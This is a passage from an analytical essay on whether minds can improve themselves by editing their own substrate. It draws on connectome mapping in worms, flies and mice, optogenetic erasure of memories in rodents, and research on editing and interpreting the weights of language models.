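Someone who doubled the number of neurons in a brain would have to find out whether it works better to keep the same number of synapses per neuron or to double that too. If the number stayed the same, each neuron would connect directly to half as large a share of the brain. Keeping that share constant would require twice as many synapses per neuron and four times as many overall.

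The woman can't do most of this by editing synapses, since living neurons can't fire ten times faster and her skull has no room for twice as many. Hanson's suggestion is better suited to a brain that runs on a computer.

### Whether self-reference is the obstacle

People find rabbit brains hard to understand in many of the same ways as their own, so the point about Yampolskiy's squirrel applies to people too. This counts against the moving-target objection, which attributes the woman's failure to a mind's inability to understand itself. A rabbit's brain is much smaller than a human's, and a scientist who studies one isn't studying herself, so neither the regress nor the race explains why rabbit brains are so hard to understand.

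A simpler explanation is that all brains are complicated, badly organised from an engineer's point of view, and hard to observe while they are working. If so, the woman would have about as much trouble improving a stranger's brain as her own. She might even do better with her own, because she could report what each change felt like.

Even if this reply is right, a human brain is probably harder to understand than a rabbit's, and a more advanced brain might be harder still, as premise 2 says. But the difficulty would come from the brain's complexity and would be the same for anyone who studied it. Better microscopes, more researchers and better theories can all reduce that difficulty, but they couldn't overcome a logical barrier to self-understanding.

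Self-reference does cause one serious problem, because the woman judges her edits with the brain she is editing. If a change makes her overconfident, she may conclude that it was a great success. A person with psychosis may be just as certain of beliefs that everyone else can see are false. Making a rabbit overconfident wouldn't affect the scientist's judgement.

The remedy is to have someone else judge the changes. The woman could set tests in advance, have a friend score them and give the friend the power to reverse any change. Her edits couldn't damage the friend's judgment, much as EURISKO's heuristics couldn't alter the part of its code that Lenat had protected. The friend would need to tell whether she was thinking better or worse, but wouldn't have to understand her brain.

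### Brains and software

Someone editing software has several advantages that the woman lacks. An AI's mind could consist of separate modules, with notes on what each does and how the others depend on it. Even a module that nobody understands would have a label describing its purpose and the conditions under which it has worked reliably. This AI could double the size of its store of facts, or move to a computer twice as fast, without understanding how its whole mind works. It could also make the change in a copy and keep the original as a backup.

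Yudkowsky writes that evolution "never refactors its code", meaning that it never reorganises a working design to make later changes easier. His example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several words have the same meaning. Giving one of them a new meaning would make new kinds of protein possible, but it would also change the meaning of every existing gene that contains the word, which would almost certainly kill the organism. A programmer could first replace the word everywhere with a synonym and then safely give the original word a new meaning. Evolution can't do this because it can't coordinate millions of changes for the sake of a later benefit.

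A modern operating system is too large for any one person to understand, and someone who had all its source code might still not know how to make it fundamentally better. But teams of programmers improve operating systems every year, because they can work on one part at a time and test the result.

The kind of access also matters. A programmer who wants to improve a program would much rather have its source code than a memory dump, a record of every bit in the computer's memory while the program runs. Like a perfect map of the synapses in a brain, the dump is complete but has no explanations. The weights of a neural network are more like a dump than source code. An AI built from such a network would therefore lack the imaginary AI's notes, but it could still copy itself, test the copies and go back to an earlier version.

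A brain lacks two advantages that software can have, and it seems best to consider them separately. Good documentation reduces how much an editor has to find out, and copies and backups make it safer to proceed without that knowledge.

### An emulated person

Suppose scientists scanned the woman's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes the result as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long periods, and that may modify itself. Her mind would still be poorly documented, but she would have the map, the copies and the backups. Her case is therefore a useful test of how much an editor can do without understanding the mind being edited.

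Nobody has yet emulated a human being. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes models of a worm that reproduce specific behaviours and models of a whole fruit fly brain that reproduce the known activity of certain circuits. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain have run on large computers, but with simplified neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not of hardware or algorithms. It gives a budget of $100 billion for mapping the connections in a whole human brain.

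An emulated woman could try many things that require little theory. She could speed up her emulation, as Hanson proposed. She could imitate the effects of a stimulant without straining a physical heart. She could record the state of her brain when she was thinking especially well and look for ways to return to it. She could also find circuits that do something simple, such as producing a steady rhythm, and replace them with a few lines of code.

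Another possibility is to make cheaper copies. Suppose she deletes small groups of neurons from a copy, keeping each deletion only if the copy still does well on her tests, until the copy needs a tenth of the computing power and is only slightly less capable. If copies like this can do 90% of her work, the total cost falls to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

of what it was, so the same computer could support about five times as much thinking. Nobody knows whether a human brain would tolerate so much pruning, but she could find out by trying.

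An emulated person's biggest advantage is the number of tests she can run. If each test takes a week, the woman with the surgical device can do 52 a year, while a thousand emulated copies running at 100 times normal speed could do 5.2 million. The emulated person could therefore find improvements with far less understanding than a surgeon would need, though many of the early ones would probably make her faster or use less computing power without making her any wiser. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this prospect is a danger because fast, self-modified thinking could make an emulated person extremely powerful.

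Even at 5.2 million tests a year, she couldn't test every combination of changes. A thousand possible changes make almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so she would need some theory of which changes were likely to work well together. The tests also raise a moral problem, because her copies would presumably be people, and deleting one that had gone mad might amount to killing it. Deleting a copy that has lived for years is harder to accept than going back to yesterday's backup, which some would regard as no worse than losing a day's memories.

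An unchanged copy of her can judge the edited copies, so she doesn't have to judge her edits with an edited brain. This works well as long as the unchanged copy can recognise better thinking. It could check whether an edited copy solves known problems faster or makes fewer mistakes, but it might struggle to tell a brilliant new idea from a persuasive error. To tell them apart, she would need proofs, experiments or some other check that didn't depend on her own opinion.

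## Mapping and editing real synapses in worms, flies and mice

Nobody has a device like the woman's, but biologists have mapped the nervous system of a worm and the brain of a fly synapse by synapse. They have also deliberately changed synapses in living rats and mice.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses, according to Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017), in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*. Biologists published its connectome, or wiring map, in 1986, after tracing the neurons through electron-microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) explains that the map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which some later researchers filled by assuming that a few neurons were typical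 of the rest. According to the same paper, a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much the diagram leaves out. They engineered worms whose neurons become active when a laser hits them and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one head neuron at a time, 30 seconds apart, and recorded which others responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. By a strict statistical test, a signal passed from one neuron to the other in 1,310 pairs (6%).

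They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses between the two neurons, and used the neurons' genes to infer whether it would excite or inhibit. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but the simulation was bad at predicting how strongly each neuron would respond. Its R<sup>2</sup> was below 0, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for guessing the average response for every pair.

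The predictions were poor partly because counting synapses is a crude way to estimate a connection's strength. When Randi and colleagues instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections to the map, the predictions matched the measurements better, but still poorly.

Some signals also bypass synapses. Neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. The neuron RID has only a few weak connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron wouldn't respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses were weak or absent.

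The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, and wrong assumptions about timing could explain some of the simulation's errors. But the experiment also found no signal between many directly connected neurons, and that mismatch doesn't depend on any simulation.

More recent work has the same difficulty. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), researchers simulated the worm's wiring to find groups of neurons that are active in step. These groups differed from those in the measured signals, although the two datasets cover slightly different neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) instead fits a model to recordings of activity in a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards.

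Forty years after the first map, biologists still can't reliably predict from it how strongly one of the worm's neurons will affect another, because the wiring diagram omits the neuropeptides and much of what determines a connection's strength. Self-reference isn't the obstacle here, just as it isn't with rabbit brains.

### The fly

The FlyWire project's map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, is several hundred times larger. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections between them, excluding the weakest connections. A single connection can consist of many synapses, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports a total of around 10<sup>8</sup> synapses.

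Some predictions from this map have been strikingly successful. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a simulation of the whole fly brain in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, fires if the total passes a threshold, and gradually loses the total if no more input arrives. The researchers supplied only the wiring and the chemical each neuron releases, which indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

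When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, the simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to tastes and are required for a fly to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the researchers confirmed this by activating the real neurons with light. The same method worked for a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae.

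The fly result looks much better than the worm result, but the tests were different. The fly simulation had to identify which neurons would respond to signals from particular sense cells, while the worm simulation had to predict the size of the response for every pair of neurons. The fly researchers also relied on earlier biological work to know which cells sense sugar, because the map doesn't show this.

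Other studies of the fly also start from a known function. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits that receive touch signals from bristles on the head, to explain how a fly aims its grooming at the right spot. They had already described how the bristle neurons are arranged and which movements they trigger. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) applied wiring data to the visual system, which is also well studied.

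It is harder to work out an unknown function from the wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, tried this with six cell types in the fly's visual system. He inferred from their connections that they detect the orientation of whatever the fly sees at each point and help it recognise shapes. He offered this as a prediction for experiments to test.

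Experiments are necessary because people can interpret the same map in different ways. Some researchers noticed that short paths link almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which suggests that signals could spread everywhere. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) models the activity that the wiring would produce and finds small, independent circuits. Stimulating one would have little effect on neurons outside it. The paper proposes to settle the matter by stimulating real neurons and seeing how far the signals go.

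A map of one fly's brain is also only a rough guide to another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with an earlier map of part of a different fly's brain. Strong connections were mostly the same in both, but connection strengths were surprisingly variable, even within one animal. The most common type of cell in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in the FlyWire fly. Editing a fly's memories would therefore probably require a map of that particular fly's brain.

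### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports more than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses in that volume. The human brain has about 200,000 times as many synapses. The reconstruction still needs a lot of checking by hand, and the researchers had proofread only some of the neurons.

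Before cutting up the mouse's visual cortex to map its wiring, researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes how they trained an artificial neural network on the recordings to estimate how each neuron would respond to videos the mouse had never seen. They compared these responses with the wiring and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. They needed both the recordings and the wiring map to find this general rule, and they did not try to predict the cortex's activity from its wiring alone.

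### A perfect map of a microprocessor

Better maps and more recordings should fill many of these gaps. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much we would understand if there were no gaps. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console.

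Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. A transistor is much simpler than a neuron and always responds to the same input in the same way, so this map was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at once and remove any of them. The behaviours they studied were the chip starting up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

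Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by studying animals or people in whom it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two. These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding two digits, that one game needs during start-up and another doesn't. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

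The other methods also gave results that looked like findings about real brains:

| Method | What it found | The truth about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | Some responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
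| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | One store of numbers affected a second, but in Pitfall not the reverse | Each affects the other |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip computes |

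An engineer would say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in a few small stores, and moves on to the next. None of the methods produced anything close to this description.

The choice of games caused some of the failure. Jonas and Kording point out that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because they could have seen which transistors that operation needs. They also think a correct theory of the chip would be fairly easy to test if someone proposed one. Brains also differ from chips in many ways, and some methods may work better on brains.

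But people can understand the chip. A small team designed it in a few years, and students learn how such chips work. Even with a complete map and unlimited recordings, the methods failed on a system much simpler than the people using them. This suggests that neuroscience is more likely to lack good theories and experiments than to be studying something minds like ours can't understand.

The simulation would also let someone prune the chip by trial and error, as an emulated person could prune a copy of her brain. To get a chip with fewer transistors that still runs these three games, they would have to delete transistors one at a time rather than all 1,565 at once, because some may be backups for each other. If they tested only whether the games start, they could miss a later failure, such as a crash on the second level of Donkey Kong.

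### Switching a fear off and on

Researchers have edited synapses in living animals with far less information than a connectome. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) removed a rat's learned fear and then brought it back. Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, and long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting decrease.

A rat that repeatedly hears a tone just before a shock learns to fear the tone. Nabavi and colleagues replaced the tone with light. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the rats' hearing regions, and placed an optical fibre above the lateral amygdala, an area essential for learned fear. A flash of light activated the nerve fibres that normally carry signals about sound to this area. To measure fear, they counted how often a rat pressed a lever for sugar water, because frightened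 rats press less.

The main experiment, on 12 rats, went as follows:

1. The researchers flashed the light ten times, each time with a shock. When they later flashed the light alone, the rats pressed the lever much less.
2. They gave 900 flashes at one per second, which weakens the synapses. The next day the light no longer frightened the rats.
3. They gave five bursts of 100 flashes at 100 per second, which strengthens the synapses. The next day the fear was back.
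4. They repeated the slow and fast flashes, and the fear disappeared and returned again.

The changes to the synapses were modest. In a separate group of anaesthetised rats, the slow flashes reduced the response in the amygdala to 82% of its original size and the fast flashes raised it to 118%. The flashes used to test the memory left the response almost unchanged, at 102%. A rat continued to the later stages only if the light reduced its lever pressing by more than 30% on two consecutive days, so the main results come from animals in which the training had clearly worked.

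Two controls support the claim that this was a memory. Rats that received the light and the shocks at separate times didn't become afraid of the light. The fast flashes had no effect on rats that hadn't yet learned the fear, so strengthening these synapses isn't frightening in itself. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a particular subset of the synapses, or changed something else that the fast flashes couldn't reproduce.

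The fast flashes also failed to restore a fear that rats had lost in the ordinary way, by seeing the light many times without a shock. These rats behaved just like the ones whose synapses the researchers had weakened, so an editor who judged only by behaviour couldn't have told which rats the flashes would work on.

*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* (2021) later reported similar effects in mice. Weakening the synapses a day after training greatly reduced the animals' fear of a tone for up to 14 days, and strengthening them restored it. The weakening didn't affect the animals' fear of the place where they had received the shocks.

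### Erasing a skill

The light in these experiments affected all the fibres that carried the protein, whether or not they were involved in the memory. Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, found a way to target only the synapses that had recently grown.

Most synapses that excite a neuron in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps that grow as the synapse strengthens. The researchers designed a protein that collects in recently formed or enlarged spines and shrinks them under blue light. They put it into the motor cortex of mice and trained the mice to balance on a rotating rod. In their review, Hoshiba and colleagues, one of whom led the experiment, report that the training changed about 15% of spines in about 16% of neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex.

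When the researchers then shone blue light on the motor cortex, the mice lost the skill. The University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* (2015) describes this as a reversal of what the mice had learned. Those that had improved the most during training lost the most.

The light did no harm to trained mice without the special protein, so the light alone wasn't responsible. The effect also depended on which new spines shrank. When the researchers shrank spines that had grown while the mice learned a different task, the mice could still balance on the rod. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* adds that erasing the rod skill didn't affect a different task the mice had learned earlier. According to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, the light worked immediately after training or a day later, but not after two days. The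 researchers think that by then the protein was marking spines that had grown for unrelated reasons.

### From undoing a change to designing one

In both experiments, the hard part was changing the right synapses, and the brain had already done that during training. The experimenters found a way to reverse the change without knowing how those synapses produce fear or balance, much as a person can undo an edit to a document in a language they can't read.

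To add a new skill to a brain, someone would have to know which synapses to change. In the test that *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) calls "mimicry", researchers take an animal that has never learned a task, make the synaptic changes that learning would have made, and check whether the animal has the memory. The review found very little evidence that this is possible. Researchers can now use light to strengthen a single chosen synapse in a living animal, so tools aren't the only obstacle.

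Copying a learned change to the brain might be easier than designing a new one. When Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues erased the rod skill and trained the mice again, mostly the same spines grew back. In principle, someone could record which spines grew and enlarge them directly to restore the skill without practice. But this would only restore what the mouse had learned before. The recording would be of little use for another mouse, whose neurons have spines in different places.

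Researchers have gone further by working with whole neurons. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) reviews experiments in which they labelled hippocampal neurons that were active during an experience and later switched them on with light. This can make a mouse recall a fear, and in adult mice it has brought back forgotten memories from infancy. It can also create a false memory. If researchers shock a mouse in one place while switching on the neurons that were active earlier in a harmless box, the mouse becomes afraid of the harmless box. To create this memory, they rely on neurons that already represented the box and on the mouse's normal way of learning from shocks.

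Hoshiba and colleagues describe an experiment that relied less on what an animal had already learned. Researchers repeatedly stimulated a chosen group of neurons together, and afterwards those neurons sometimes became active together on their own. The researchers had created a new pattern of activity, though not a skill, by letting the synapses adjust themselves.

Synapses may not always be the right thing to edit. In another experiment described in the same review, a drug prevented the strengthening of synapses that normally follows learning, and the mice seemed to forget that a place was dangerous. But when the researchers used light to switch on the neurons that had been active during the learning, the mice showed fear. Some of the memory must have survived without the stronger synapses, perhaps in the pattern of connections between neurons.

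These experiments changed particular fears, memories and skills, but none improved an animal's general ability. The closest any came to an improvement was recovering something the animal had forgotten. Strengthening synapses indiscriminately may be harmful. Hoshiba and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which researchers strengthened many synapses in the hippocampus just before the animals had to learn their way around. The animals kept their old memories of places but had trouble forming new ones, possibly because too few synapses could still grow stronger.

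## Editing the weights of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Anyone who has the file of its weights can read each one, set it to any value, and restore the old values from a copy. Biologists can't change synapses in a living brain this precisely, and they can't restore a brain from a backup. Editing weights is very close to using the surgical device in the thought experiment, so it is a good test of how much such a device would help.

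### What a weight does

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, and the final list determines the prediction. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately.

A weight sets how strongly one number affects another. Suppose an artificial neuron has inputs of 2, 1 and 3, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.6. If someone raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6, the total becomes 0.8.

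The effect on this neuron is easy to calculate, but the effect on the model's answers depends on all the other weights. GPT-J, which is used in several experiments below, has 6 billion of them. The file contains no explanation of what any weight is for, because no person chose their values.

### Changing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a language model. In one example, a model places the Space Needle in Seattle, and an editor wants it to answer "Paris" instead.

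They first looked for the place where the model retrieves such facts, using a technique called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its internal activity.
2. Add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" and run it again. The model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one piece of the recorded activity. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, that piece carries information about the answer.

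They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at just one position, in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points. At that position the MLPs mattered much more than attention.

ROME therefore edits an MLP in one of the middle layers. It treats a grid of weights in the MLP, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key, *k*, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying it by *W* produces the value, another list, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. The editor computes the key for "Space Needle" and then searches for a new value, *v*, that makes the model answer "Paris". In its simplest form, the edit is:

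W′ = W + (v − Wk)k<sup>T</sup> / (k<sup>T</sup>k)

The added term supplies the difference between the old value and the new one. It is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In GPT-2 XL, *W* contains about 10 million weights and the edit can change all of them, but only 8,000 numbers determine the change.

The formula also shows why editing one fact can change others. If *q* is another subject's key and k<sup>T</sup>q is zero, that subject's value stays the same. If k<sup>T</sup>q is 30% of k<sup>T</sup>k, its value shifts by 30% of the change in *k*'s value. The full version of ROME reduces this interference by using statistics about the keys that ordinary text produces.

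Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. The new answer became more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. For similar subjects that shouldn't have changed, the correct answer was more likely than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then described him working with "a fellow physician", but it didn't change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine.

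ROME edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still give it as Seattle's iconic landmark, because the model stores the two associations separately.

### Finding a fact and changing it

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that an editor should find where a model stores a fact and make the change there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the most information about the fact.

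The tracing results had almost no relationship to how well edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts well outside the range of layers that editing methods normally use, but edits within that range still changed those facts.

ROME did so well at every layer tested except the last that tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. At best, tracing explained another 3.2% of the variation. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) also found that accurate edits were possible at many layers, in both the attention parts and the MLPs.

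Hase and colleagues suggest as an explanation that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the information from earlier layers, so a strong enough change in one can override what the others contribute.

Understanding the model is still useful despite this result. Causal tracing helped to show that the end of the subject's name is a good place to intervene, and ROME's formula is based on the picture of keys and values. The editor needed to know roughly how the model recalls facts, but not where the particular fact is located. Premise 1 of the moving-target objection, that an improver must understand what it improves, is therefore too vague for us to predict which knowledge an editor will need.

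### Side effects on related facts

Later tests have found much lower success rates for fact editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. Many of the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, and cut the answer off at the correct length. A model could therefore pass even if, on its own, it would have made an early mistake or added something false at the end.

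An edited model may also have learned less than its answers suggest. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model then completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed in this way. The edits seem to have linked the name to the word "English" without making much use of the words in between.

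Editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If a footballer joins a new team, the player's coach should change but not their nationality. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. *SUIT* (2025) tested logical consequences specifically and found that they followed only 19% to 26% of the time, depending on the method.

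Ordinary training has side effects too. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained recent models, with up to 31 billion weights, on false statements such as "the capital of France is Lyon". Afterwards, the models were wrong about roughly 36% of the connected facts they had previously got right. Some of these errors were five links away from the edited fact. The smallest of the four models was least affected, which gives some support to the idea that more capable systems are harder to change without side effects. But four models are a small sample, and a true update might do less harm than a falsehood that conflicts with much of what a model has learned.

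### Thousands of edits

Small side effects can add up over many edits. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, tries to prevent this by allowing only changes that leave a large sample of other keys with their old values. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed that the method works well for up to about 3,000 edits, but found that performance declines after about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1.

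The collapse can happen much sooner and be easy to miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the edited models did no better than guessing on MMLU, even though the standard tests still showed that every edit had succeeded.

One gentler method left the MMLU score at exactly 62.75%, but it made the model worse at choosing which document to rely on when documents contradict one another, an ability MMLU doesn't measure. Anand tested this by giving the model contradictory documents and asking about facts that nobody had edited. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. An emulated person who tested her copies only on exam questions would miss this kind of harm.

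These failures resemble the race in the moving-target objection because each edit can make the model a worse starting point for the next, although the models weren't becoming too intelligent to understand. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions in which a grid of weights has its strongest effects, and that the model's general abilities depend on those directions. Protecting them preserved much more of the models' ability, even over 20,000 edits.

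Other methods also do better. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B scored about as well as the original on most general tests after 10,000 edits with its method. Repeated editing therefore doesn't have to cause the collapse. Editors avoided much of it by learning which changes to rule out, without having to understand the rest of the network.

### Reading the network

Understanding the weights is harder than editing them. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model neuron by neuron. Neurons probably do this because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

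A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network trained to undo this mixing. It represents the model's activity as a combination of "features" from a very large set, with a penalty during training for using too many at once. Many of the features correspond to things people can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a related kind of network to do the work of a model's MLPs. This let them draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another as the model produces a particular answer. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

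When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This came closer to an engineer's account than anything Jonas and Kording got from trying neuroscience methods on a microprocessor.

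The explanations are still far from complete:

- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.
- When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their features for the MLPs of a small 18-layer model, the result chose the same next word or word fragment in only half of the test cases. They had left out the easy cases, where the model was very confident.
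- A graph covers a single prompt. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.
- The original graphs show what information attention moves, but not why the model moves it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have begun to fill this gap.

None of these figures measures how much of a model people understand. A researcher may be satisfied with an explanation that leaves out most of what happened, and a substitute may get the right answer in a different way than the model does.

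Another approach is to make a network easier to read from the start. Its designers can force most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. They can also store knowledge separately. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a model that looks up short sequences of words in a memory table, so the editor can change entries there and leave the rest of the network alone. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests. This resembles the documented modules that Yudkowsky imagined for an AI, although only the memory is separate and the rest of the network is as hard to read as before.

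### Whether understanding has made models more capable

Editing can correct a model's mistakes, but only a few at a time. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B got 10,467 of 19,249 questions wrong. Correcting each one separately would take more than 10,000 edits, which is enough to ruin the model's MMLU score when the edits are made with AlphaEdit. A better method might avoid this damage, but the model would have learned some 10,000 answers without becoming any better at reasoning.

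Almost all of a model's ability comes from training. The training program measures the error in the model's predictions on a batch of text. It then uses calculus to work out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with more text.

This solves a problem that the woman with the surgical device could not solve, because she had to test one synapse at a time. Testing GPT-J's weights separately would take 6 billion runs of the model, but the training program gets the same information about all of them with roughly the computation of three runs. The program uses the measured error as its evaluator and calculates only which way to move each weight, without any information about what the weight represents.

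Training can also be a better way to add facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that presents a new fact within a story and trains the model to reason with it. The method improved the model's use of the fact and didn't lower its MMLU score.

So far, looking inside models has mainly helped researchers explain answers, change particular ones and limit the damage from editing. None of the studies above used an understanding of a model's weights to make it generally more capable. The evidence is against premise 1 as a claim about all improvement, since training has improved models enormously while people understood little of what the weights did. The evidence supports the thought experiment's narrower claim that perfect access isn't enough for an editor to know what to change.

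### Could a model rebuild itself in a readable form?

Some people conclude that an AI needs fairly interpretable code to edit itself usefully, which a seed AI would have and a trained network lacks. A model that examined its own weights would face the same difficulties as a human researcher. On this view, neural networks will improve themselves mainly by helping to train new ones, which takes far more resources than rewriting a few lines of code.

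*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* agrees that today's AIs don't understand their own weights, but expects this to change. It suggests that a future AI might learn to edit its weights directly, or work out how to build "a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself". In the second case, the original AI would need to be good at designing AI but wouldn't have to understand its own weights.

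Whether this is possible depends partly on whether a readable mind can be as capable as an opaque one. EURISKO was far more readable than a language model but far less capable. Von Neumann saw vision as having no description shorter than the wiring behind it. If intelligence is similar, a complete explanation of a capable network might be about as long as the network itself. The replacement for the 18-layer model, an early attempt at a more readable version, still gets half of the harder predictions wrong.

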